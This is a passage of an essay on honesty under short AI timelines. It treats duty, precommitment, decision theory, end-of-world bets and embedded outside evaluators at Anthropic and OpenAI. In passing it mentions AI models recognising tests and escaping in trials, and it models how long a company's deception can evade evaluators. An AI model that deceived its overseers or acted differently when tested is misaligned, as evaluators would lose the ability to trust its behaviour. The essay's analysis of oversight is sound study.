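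Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a possible example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). In September the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could really kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei also called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high", though he has elsewhere put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Whether that was misleading depends partly on how a viewer understands "high". If it was, Amodei was playing the danger down, as an executive about to sell shares might, whereas a researcher tempted to frighten a legislature would exaggerate it.

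### What campaigners leave out

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups pay online creators to make videos about AI, and that the videos do not always mention the direst forecasts. Some cover milder subjects, such as how researchers measure AI progress. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

A video that explains one true thing and omits another is misleading if viewers would judge its message differently once they knew who had paid for it and what the funder really feared. Otherwise, the omission need not deceive anyone, and teachers simplify in the same way. Political donations raise a similar problem. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* traces donations to a network of campaign groups that support AI safety candidates. Anonymous donors gave at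 least $5.5 million through a nonprofit. Six other donors, including Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, gave directly and publicly.

American law allows such secrecy, and groups across the political spectrum use it. At the time, the AI industry's campaign groups were attacking AI safety candidates with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump. A campaigner who did not expect AI until 2060 would have faced the same opponents and might well have used the same methods.

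Some groups have made frankness a policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders are among the most pessimistic in the field, gives three reasons in its published account of how it communicates. First, it says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, so few groups state it bluntly. Second, it says that audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and can tell when they are being manipulated. Third, it wants measures so drastic that it believes only the full message could persuade anyone to take them. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI also argues for telling politicians plainly about the risk of extinction and trusting them to understand.

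These reasons are strategic and could change if bluntness stopped working. Still, some people with very short timelines have concluded that honesty serves them best, partly because they need a lot of cooperation quickly. A LessWrong user sympathetic to the institute's aims argued that even this camp, which is candid about the danger, avoids certain topics concerning what it hopes will come afterwards, such as whose values a superhuman AI should follow. The user wrote that outsiders notice the omission and come up with sinister explanations for it.

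### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he led the AI Futures Project. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and told them that if they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the shares in its profits that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth.

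He held some of the shortest timelines in the field. At about that time he gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. A selfish person with those beliefs should have signed, because he could have spent the money in the few good years he expected, and his silence would have done less harm to his reputation than to other people's safety.

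People who expect catastrophe soon may find it easier to speak candidly because their careers matter less to them, but that expectation does less to reduce the value of cash. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, which put his equity at risk, is therefore better evidence of principle than his resignation alone would be. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the threat and released former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known that he would when he refused.

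Anthropic, like OpenAI, bought silence. In *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Habryka wrote that private information made him confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, the company backed down only after the outcry over OpenAI. One of its founders said that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. The post calls this "a straightforward lie", because former employees said that the secrecy clauses were explicit.

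If that is right, a company with short timelines failed to be candid. But a company that expected reputations to be worthless soon would have had no reason to pay people not to criticise it. Employers in many industries use such clauses, which suggests that the motive was routine legal caution.

The agreements also distort the evidence, because people who signed them could not tell their stories and outsiders could not count how many had signed. The public knows about Kokotajlo because he refused, so his case does not show how most people in his position behaved, just as FTX does not show how most donors behave.

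### People who have stopped saving for retirement

Some people in AI safety plan for a short future. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not putting money into a retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Hendrycks gave the magazine a similar reason, saying he expected machines to have automated everything by the time he could draw on a pension, if people were still there at all.

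Not saving for retirement is a reasonable choice for people who expect a catastrophe soon, if their forecasts are right. At a yearly hazard of 20 percent, the chance of surviving thirty years to collect a pension is about 1 in 800. At 5 percent it is about 21 percent, so saving still makes some sense, especially for anyone who would be poor without it. Earlier generations seem to have responded to the threat of nuclear war in the same way. In 1993 the political scientist Bruce Russett and the economist Joel Slemrod published survey evidence that Americans who had come to fear nuclear war less were saving more.

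Nobody knows how many people in AI safety have cut their saving, since the reports come from interviews with a few prominent pessimists. Even if many have, that would show only that they act on their forecasts. Spending a pension contribution on a holiday breaks no promise and misleads nobody. If the forecast is wrong, the person who made it is the most likely to suffer, unless a family depends on the money.

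Saving is one way to check whether people believe their own forecasts, and this helps test the last-period argument. If a short horizon by itself made people deceitful, those who have stopped saving should be among the least candid in the field. But Soares leads an institute with a policy of bluntness, and much of the criticism it attracts is for sounding too alarming in public.

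## Reasons for honesty that do not depend on a future

The third step of the researcher's argument treats avoiding later distrust as the reason to be honest. Kokotajlo probably had another reason for refusing to promise OpenAI his silence, since he expected to have little time to benefit from a good reputation. Such a reason has to apply even on the last day. It might come from duty, a commitment that a person refuses to reconsider, the logic of choosing alongside people who think alike, or a person's character and religious beliefs.

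### Duty on a dissolving island

Immanuel Kant described a kind of last round in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter throughout the world while a murderer sentenced to death is still in prison. Executing him can no longer protect the society or deter anyone in it. Kant held that the islanders must still execute him before they leave, because he deserves it and because they would otherwise share in the injustice.

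Duindam explains in *How can punishment be justified?* that Kant allowed a court to consider a punishment's usefulness only after finding that the person deserves it. Punishing people just because it benefits society treats them as tools, so Kant rejected the saying that one man should die rather than a whole people perish.

Kant's island example has embarrassed many of his admirers, partly because he warned that "bloodguilt" would cling to people who let the murderer live. In *The Symbol of Justice*, Thomason reads bloodguilt as a symbol of how demanding justice feels to us. Thomason also finds it puzzling that Kant worried about one missed execution and not about the decision to dissolve the state, since he thought it gravely wrong to live without a legal order.

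A reader can reject the execution and still accept the form of Kant's reasoning. His reason to act comes from a crime that has already happened, so it holds even if there is no future. Promises can work the same way. If a colleague gave the researcher confidential data in return for a promise of secrecy, the colleague took a risk because of that promise, and a forecast of catastrophe does not change that. A lie to the committee also wrongs the legislators at the moment they hear it, because the researcher is using their votes for a purpose they have had no fair chance to judge. In an essay from the same year, Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is hiding.

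Many people find this self-absorbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the worry that such duties let each of us keep our "own moral house in order" while the world becomes much worse. It also discusses a paradox. If lying is wrong, it seems strange to forbid one lie that would prevent ten. Defenders of duty can answer that each person has a duty not to lie, rather than a duty to minimise lies in the world. That answer is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks honesty would lead to everyone's death.

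Some philosophers therefore let duties give way when enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a rule a threshold constraint if it forbids a type of act only up to a certain point. Cook argues in a philosophy thesis that this moderate position is still a genuine ethics of duty. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* notes that on this view even the most serious constraints can yield.

Extinction makes thresholds for lying hard to set. With about eight billion people alive, a lie that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. If the threshold were 1,000 expected lives, people who work on extinction risk would nearly always be allowed to lie, while almost everyone else would still have to be honest. A defender of thresholds can avoid this by adding conditions beyond high stakes, for example that the disaster is nearly certain without the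 lie and that the lie is likely to prevent it. The engineer who lied about the dam would meet both conditions, but the researcher would meet neither.

### Commitments that are not open to recalculation

A binding commitment is a promise that a person keeps even if breaking it later looks better. In an October 2008 essay, Yudkowsky tested the idea on an extreme case. He began with a serial killer who confesses to a Catholic priest. If priests reported killers, Yudkowsky reasoned, killers would not confess, and no priest would get the chance to talk one out of killing again. He then imagined a secular confessor with an equally strict rule of secrecy, who hears from a visitor about a plan to wipe out humanity the next day with a home-made biological weapon. Yudkowsky did not think it obvious that the confessor should tell anyone.

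Suppose that ten people make such plans over the years, each with a small chance of success, and that the confessor can dissuade three in ten of those who confess. If the confessor never breaks a confidence, all ten confess and seven go ahead. If the confessor is known to report such plans, perhaps only one confesses. The police stop that one, and the other nine go ahead. Secrecy is then safer, even with humanity at stake. But if at least four would confess anyway, reporting prevents more of the plans than secrecy does.

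Once the visitor has confessed, however, revealing the secret would stop a plot that keeping it might not. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has already cooperated because they expected cooperation in return. On this account, the reason for secrecy is that the visitor confessed because they trusted the listener to keep the secret, so it holds even if nobody ever confesses again. Most people will still think that a would-be mass murderer's trust matters very little compared with everyone's lives. The reason disappears if the visitor would have confessed to anybody, trusted or not.

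Such a commitment must also be believable. A priest who broke the seal of confession would face condemnation from the entire church. Yudkowsky admitted that a secular confessor would need something equally convincing and suggested that a future lie detector might provide it.

His more practical conclusion about honesty was that if others can guess that a person would lie to save the world, they will stop believing that person just when the world is at stake. The researcher faces this problem because the legislators know what the researcher fears.

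Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, gives a reason for strict rules that does not depend on what others expect. Yudkowsky thought people should distrust their own conclusion that a wrong act is justified. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* calls the human brain "corrupted hardware" because seizing power can seem righteous and altruistic to a person whether or not it would help anyone else.

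Such a bias can have a large effect. Suppose that a certain kind of lie would do good in 1 percent of cases. A person recognises 90 percent of these cases, but wishful thinking also makes the lie look justified in 10 percent of the others. Then only about 8 percent of the lies that look justified really are. Even if more careful checking reduced that 10 percent to 1 percent, slightly more than half of the lies that looked justified would not be. A deadline makes this worse by leaving less time to check.

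Yudkowsky also warned that lies sometimes go badly wrong for reasons the liar never considered, because the liar has to protect each lie from every fact that could expose it. He answered the suggestion that people could simply include these risks in their calculations by saying that the same unreliable brain would do the calculating. He wanted an unfinished AI system to follow a similar rule and shut down, without considering the question again, if it ever concluded that it should deceive its programmers.

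He did not always apply his rule, though. In the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded the Norwegian ferry *Hydro* to sink a shipment of heavy water meant for Germany's atomic programme. When a watchman found them, Haukelid said they were escaping from the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to ignore them. Haukelid considered warning him, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank.

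One of Yudkowsky's injunctions is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it seems right, because you are far more likely to be mistaken. Yet he could not condemn Haukelid, and he doubted whether he could endorse any rule for every possible situation. He also thought that Germany would very probably not have built a bomb anyway, in which case even this admired exception rested on an exaggerated view of the threat.

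Paul Christiano, whose forecasts of an AI takeover appeared earlier, proposed a more flexible approach in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that if he chooses an option, everyone will know, and will always have known, that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If the legislators had always known that the researcher would describe 4 escapes in 50 trials as happening "routinely", they would have ignored the testimony, so the lie would have gained nothing.

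Christiano also discusses betrayals that will probably stay hidden. Suppose Alice has a 50 percent chance of discovering one betrayal by Bob and a 5 percent chance of discovering another. Christiano expects her opinion of Bob to fall about ten times as far if she discovers the second, partly because people think cheating in secret reveals more about character. If the first discovery would lower her opinion by 10 points and the second by 100, Bob loses 5 points on average either way. But he escapes either loss if the world ends before Alice can act on her opinion, so this part of the argument depends on a future.

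Two reasons for honesty remain even when catastrophe is near. People judge character before they decide whom to trust, and similar people tend to make similar choices. Christiano acknowledges that some of his reasons work only under an unusual theory of choice. He also treats a promise as one consideration among others, and says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away a secret. Six years later he still broadly agreed with the essay, though with less conviction, and was more willing to accept moral norms without first justifying them by their consequences.

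In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman objects that Christiano's test gives too much influence to hostile observers. Someone considering hiding Anne Frank's family would have to count the disapproval of Nazi neighbours as a reason not to. The same problem could arise at an AI company that would never hire someone it knew would expose flaws in its safety tests. An employee who applied Christiano's test would have to count the fact that the company would not have hired them as a reason to keep quiet. The test works best among people who deserve cooperation, but it provides no way to identify them.

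Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) examines what happens when people let survival override their other principles. Her example is a rule that companies should not build something that most experts think has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Many people hesitate to support this rule because they fear that government control of AI could lead to totalitarianism. She argues that a safety movement that dismissed this fear would make totalitarianism somewhat more likely, turn people who hate totalitarianism into opponents, and give cover to anyone who wanted power for other reasons. The movement's own members would also work with less energy and worse judgment, because part of each of them would still object.

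Salamon expects similar harm when people override other principles. As a remedy, she suggests setting rules in advance for when one principle gives way to another. Jewish law, for example, permits people to break the Sabbath to save a life, and those who do still respect the Sabbath. A comparable rule might allow the researcher to stay silent about unpublished data but never to give a false figure.

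She concedes that putting survival first may sometimes be best even without such a rule. One reader doubted that better ethical rules would help much, since societies restricted leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals only after the damage was obvious. If people agree only after they see the damage, carefully respecting everyone's principles may not produce agreement before an extinction.

### Cooperating with someone once

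Some theorists go further and argue that a purely self-interested person can have reason to cooperate in a game played only once. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, tested this idea on twenty of his friends. Each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate with or defect against all nineteen others. The payoffs were those of the researcher's game, in dollars. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

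Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had hoped that all twenty would cooperate. They were all intelligent and faced the same problem, so he thought valid reasoning should lead them to the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 should both get 39. If everyone was going to make the same choice, each would get $57 by cooperating but only $19 by defecting. He called people "superrational" if they reason this way and expect the others to do so too. But 14 friends defected and got $43 each, while the 6 who cooperated got $15 each.

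Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, lost sleep over his choice but defected because it would not affect what anyone else did. Causal decision theory rests on the same principle. It recommends the act with the best effects and treats everything the act cannot influence as fixed. A cooperator who had defected would have received $39 rather than $15, and nobody else's choice would have changed. Causal decision theorists can accept that one friend's choice is evidence about the others' choices, but they deny that this is a reason to cooperate, because creating evidence that the others cooperate does not cause them to do so.

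Even for someone who rejects the causal view, cooperating is the better choice only if the players are very much alike. Suppose that whichever option one player chooses, the other makes the same choice with probability m. Cooperating then brings 3m points on average, and defecting brings m + 5(1 − m). Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If betraying a cooperator brought 21 points instead of 5, as in the earlier example of an exceptional opportunity, m would have to be above about 91 percent.

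In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a rival view called functional decision theory. On this view, a decision is the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place, and the right decision is the output that would have the best results overall. If the researcher played against an exact copy, the same procedure would produce both choices, so the researcher should cooperate and get 3 points instead of 1. A general resemblance between two people is not enough for this argument, because they may make the same choice for unrelated reasons.

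Functional decision theory also applies to promises, because people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting what that person will do. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift in return for payment on arrival. The driver reads faces well and helps only people who will pay. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain from the driver, so a selfish causal decision theorist would keep the money. The driver would have foreseen this and driven on. Functional decision theory recommends paying, because the same procedure that decides whether to pay also determined what the driver saw in the traveller's face.

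The driver does not have to be very good at judging whether a traveller would pay. If the driver is right with probability p, a traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability p, and one who would not gets a lift with probability 1 − p. It is better to be someone who would pay as long as the price is less than (2p − 1)/p of the rescue's value. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled many studies of lie detection and found that people could tell lies from truths 54 percent of the time. At that rate, it is better to be someone who would pay if the price is less than about 15 percent of the rescue's value, even if the two will never meet again.

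A causal decision theorist can agree that it is good to be such a person. In the desert, it would be sensible for the traveller to sign a contract or take a pill that guaranteed payment, because doing so would affect what the driver did next. Once the traveller is in town, paying can no longer affect whether the driver gives the ride. On this view, the example shows only that people can sometimes benefit from being disposed to make a choice that is irrational when they make it.

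Computer programs can be far more transparent than people. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose one player's program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects otherwise. The other player gets 3 points by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting a different one, so both can cooperate in equilibrium. But two such programs would defect against each other if one had a single extra space in its code.

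Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues found a sturdier solution in 2014. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two of these programs might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem:

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
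3. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it has a proof, the system can prove the statement itself.
4. So a proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Causal decision theorists have no objection to either result, because each player's choice of program influences what the other program does.

People cannot show each other their code, but they can partly predict each other's choices. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported an experiment in which strangers talked for up to half an hour before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then predicted what the others would do. Of the players expected to cooperate, 81 percent did, and of those expected to defect, 57 percent did, compared with 26 percent of all players. The predictions were much better than guesses, but a legislator who hears ten minutes of prepared testimony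 will learn less about the witness.

Differences between people are a greater obstacle. Hofstadter's friends received the same letter and still split 14 to 6, and the researcher and the official do not face the same choice. Other researchers tempted to exaggerate are more like the researcher. In the earlier example, ten researchers each considered a lie with a 10 percent chance of exposure, so if all ten lied, the chance that at least one lie would be exposed was 65 percent. Treating 65 percent as the risk of one's own lie makes sense if all ten will make the same choice. A causal decision theorist who expected the other nine to lie anyway would count only the 4 percentage points that a tenth lie adds.

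Superrational cooperation can also collapse through fear. Bob Wolf, another friend of Hofstadter's, imagined twenty people alone in separate rooms, each with a button. If nobody presses, each gets $1,000. Anyone who presses gets $100, and the rest then get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10 percent, so each must be about 89 percent likely to do so. Wolf said he would press. Hofstadter described how a slight doubt about one person makes each player suspect that the others share it, until pressing seems the only sensible choice. He thought clever people might be especially prone to this.

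### Character

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the friends who cooperated in Hofstadter's game, said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the con man who sold it. His reason did not depend on the other players' logic. Someone like this doesn't need to calculate whether honesty will bring a benefit, and others may find them easier to trust. According to *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, we trust the word of someone who abhors lying more than the word of someone who only wants to avoid a reputation as a liar.

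Evolution may have given people something like this disposition. In 2011 Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow and colleagues simulated the evolution of agents that could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when they had good evidence that they would not, because mistaking a lasting partner for a one-time partner did them more harm than the reverse mistake. For example, if a betrayal gains 2 points and a lasting relationship is worth 8, betraying a cooperative partner is worthwhile only when the chance that the relationship will last is below 25 percent.

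Experiments on lying suggest that many people have such a disposition. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical study, people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, and no later dealings depended on the report. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This is stronger evidence about honesty near an end than the last rounds of the New York games, which did not involve lying. However, the sums were small, and lying took money only from the experimenters.

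How a value originated does not settle whether it is worth keeping. If people evolved to be honest because they usually met again, honesty on the last day might look like a mistake, much like a craving for sugar where food is plentiful. But parents' love for their children also evolved, and few parents would give it up after learning why. This reply helps only people who already care about honesty, because evolution gives others no reason to start.

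It is uncertain whether thinking about a choice weakens people's good impulses. If it does, careful reasoning about the end of the world could itself be a danger. In 2012 David Rand and colleagues reported that people gave more to a group when they had to decide within ten seconds, but 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017 and found essentially no difference.

People can also train themselves to be honest. When Hoffman wants to achieve something by speaking, the plans that come to mind work by informing others, and concealing something takes extra effort. Hoffman argues that building a good habit is more efficient than judging every statement separately. An honest person facing the murderer at the door in Kant's example might slam the door, shout or fight. Hoffman would not object if that person thought of a lie, but would not want anyone to practise until lies came to mind easily.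 A habit of honesty takes years to form, so a person has to start long before the last round.

### Judgment after the end

For people who expect a divine judgment, as Camping's followers did, believing that the end is nearer can strengthen the incentive to be honest. Suppose a believer values each year 5 percent less than the one before and expects God to impose a 10-point penalty for a lie. If the judgment is fifty years away, the penalty counts for less than 1 point today, so a lie that gains 2 points is tempting. If it is three years away, the penalty counts for 8.6 points, which is more than the lie gains.

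Kant thought the demand for justice helps explain such beliefs. In a passage Thomason quotes, he wrote that people readily believe in a life after death so that crimes unpunished in this one can still be punished. Some evidence suggests that the belief affects behaviour. In a 2016 study by Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues, 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, secretly divided coins between distant strangers of the same religion and either themselves or their neighbours. Those who thought their god knew more about human conduct and punished it more gave the strangers a fairer share. This is a correlation, so the belief may not have caused the fairness.

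In 1901 the theologian Albert Schweitzer argued that Jesus also expected the world to end soon, with the arrival of the kingdom of God, and taught an "interim ethics" for repenting and preparing in the time that remained. On this reading, the expectation led to stricter moral demands. People were to love their enemies, give to anyone who asked and not resist those who wronged them, although a society that had to last for centuries could hardly run its courts or businesses by such rules.

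Critics of Schweitzer point out that many of these teachings come with reasons that do not mention the end of the world. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells people to love their enemies because God sends sun and rain to the just and the unjust. The belief that the kingdom was near may have made the commands more urgent without being the reason for them.

Early Christian letters also treat giving up plans as different from giving up honesty. Paul told the Christians in Corinth that time was short and that those who bought things should live as though they owned nothing. In the same letter, he warned that thieves and swindlers would not inherit the kingdom of God.

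This incentive works only if the judge cares about honesty. Believers who think that God wants their cause to win by any means may expect a reward for deceiving its enemies. People who do not believe in a judgment cannot adopt the belief just because it would make them more trustworthy. But those who believe in a judgment and think it requires honesty risk less by getting the date wrong than the researcher who lies to the committee does. A Corinthian who gave away everything and then lived for another forty years would have been poor, but would not have had to retract a lie.

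## Advance payment, outside checks and enforceable promises

Conscience and faith restrain only the people who have them, and outsiders often can't tell who does. Partners who can't rely on either may still be able to trust a promise if breaking it would bring a penalty soon, while everyone involved still expects to be around.

### Why a distant fine deters so little

Suppose someone thinks the world has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year. Its chance of surviving three years is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so a fine of 100 points due in three years counts for only 12.5 points today. A regulator would have to set the fine above 80 points to outweigh a gain of 10 points from breaking a rule. If the regulator catches only half of all offenders, the fine would have to exceed 160 points. Regulators cannot raise fines without limit, because nobody can pay more than they own.

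Collecting the fine sooner works better than increasing it. The table shows what a fine of 100 points is worth today to people with different forecasts.

| When the fine falls due | 99 percent yearly survival | 80 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one month | 99.9 | 98 | 94 |
| In six months | 99.5 | 89 | 71 |
| In one year | 99 | 80 | 50 |
| In three years | 97 | 51 | 12.5 |

Cutting a court's delay from three years to a month makes the same fine count more than seven times as much for a person in the last column, but makes little difference to a person in the first.

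### Sanctions, deposits and delivery first

The simplest way to bring a penalty forward is to impose it on the day someone discovers the breach. An official can suspend a licence, and a data provider can cut off access, without waiting for a court. Because quick action can punish innocent people, it suits sanctions that are easy to reverse.

If a third party holds a deposit, the promiser cannot avoid the penalty by going bankrupt or moving abroad. Suppose the person with the 50 percent forecast gives 100 points to a lawyer, who will return them in three years if the promise has held and hand them to the other side if not. To this person, getting 100 points back in three years is worth only 12.5 points now, so the deposit gives no more reason to keep the promise than the fine did. A deposit deters better only if the lawyer can soon check the promise and return the money. In the earlier example,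 any deposit Ann offered Ben would have to be returned to her shortly after the decision it covers.

By their own estimate, pessimists also lose most of the value of a long deposit, such as 87.5 points out of 100 locked up for three years. Someone who agrees to such a deposit either wants the deal very much or doubts the forecast.

The third arrangement is for the side with the short horizon to deliver before the other side pays. For example, a foundation that expects a long future might fund a laboratory whose staff expect a short one. The foundation wants the laboratory to run a safety test and publish the result, however it turns out. If the foundation pays in advance, the laboratory can withhold a bad result and hope that the catastrophe comes before anyone asks about it. If payment comes on the day of publication, the laboratory immediately loses the money by withholding the result.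 The laboratory must then trust the foundation to pay, but the foundation has a reputation to protect because it has many later grants to make.

Few laboratories can work for a year without income, so the two sides might divide a payment of 24 points into twelve monthly stages. Neither side then has more than 2 points at risk at any time. Whoever moves second still has a reason to cheat in the final stage, but a third party can hold the last payment until the result is out.

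### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In a bet on the end of the world, the money has to move in the opposite direction. A pessimist who wins cannot collect afterwards, so the optimist has to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of an AI catastrophe fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. The terms, as set out by Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, are these:

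- Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once.
- If AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.
- The world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".
- If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir must pay, provided that the heir inherited more than $200 from him.

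The deal doubles the money over almost 13 years, a return of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Caplan gives the same figure and regards the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below it.

For Yudkowsky, the $100 was worth taking if he thought he would probably never have to repay it. If he could have earned 2 percent a year above inflation, $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. He would then expect to lose on the $200 repayment, on average, unless he put the chance of doom above roughly 35 percent. Someone who gave the world a 50 percent chance of surviving each year would expect to repay about two cents on average.

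Yudkowsky warned readers against taking the bet as a firm statement of belief, so it is weak evidence that he put the risk above 35 percent. In the comments on Caplan's post (2017), he wrote that he had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, while Caplan had won all of his. He wanted to "exploit" this pattern by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. The sum was also small enough that he could afford to lose it for a joke.

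The bet still requires trust in the side that expects the end, because Caplan handed over his money in 2017 and Yudkowsky must be willing and able to pay 13 years later. One reader thought the main question was whether both would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's views about AI might affect whether he repays, since a person who expects the world to end before 2030 has little reason to save for that year. A 10 percent chance of default lowers Caplan's expected return from 5.5 to 4.6 percent a year, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to zero.

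Yudkowsky could have removed this risk by depositing $200 with a third party. But he would then have locked up $200 to receive $100, leaving him with less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. Pessimists benefit from such bets only if they can spend the money early, and they can't spend money that must be set aside to guarantee repayment to optimists. In this case the debt is small and public, so the harm to Yudkowsky's reputation if he failed to pay takes the place of a deposit.

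The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. The two are almost the same financially, but Caplan knew exactly why Yudkowsky wanted the money. Someone who borrows from a bank while secretly expecting never to repay is deceiving the bank.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in under four years is a return of more than 19 percent a year. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thinks such people would if they took their own view seriously.

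That inference is too hasty, because lenders don't offer large unsecured loans that are due only if the world survives. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a similar bet for €10,000, one participant said they could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest, and that the rate could rise. People who hope to prevent the catastrophe may also prefer to spend money on that rather than on enjoying themselves. In the €10,000 bet, the advance payment went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.

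### Evaluators inside the companies

Some promises, such as a company's promise not to train a model beyond a certain limit, have to be kept continuously, so outsiders need someone to keep checking. Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late or miss too much, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release, much of the danger depends on the company's own procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

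In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes.

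OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose terms differ. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which gives a fuller account of Apollo's terms.

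| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access much like an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records | Six people for four months, on four agreed questions |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Two reports. Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
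| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information, and METR may say that it did | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include a period for fixing problems before publication. This gives the company time to repair a weakness before attackers can read about it, but it also delays when the public can react.

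### How much the lag shrinks

The first results from Anthropic came on November 5, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the company's August report on the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public therefore learned of the disagreement less than four months after July 15.

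The timing of METR's review is a useful guide to how fast evaluators might expose a betrayal, even though this case was only a difference of judgment. In the earlier calculation, at a yearly hazard of 20 percent, a deception worth 21 points a round became the better choice if detection took longer than about six months, so four months would be soon enough. At a hazard of 50 percent the limit was two months, and METR's review would have come too late.

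Evaluators may also fail to notice deception. Suppose a company secretly exceeds a training limit at a hazard of 20 percent, and evaluators who notice will expose it after three months, while everyone else would take four years. If the deception brings the company 5 points a round, a 17 percent chance that the evaluators notice is enough to make honesty the better choice. If it brings 21 points, they must notice 91 percent of the time. If the company can also delay publication by another three months, even evaluators who always notice do not quite deter it.

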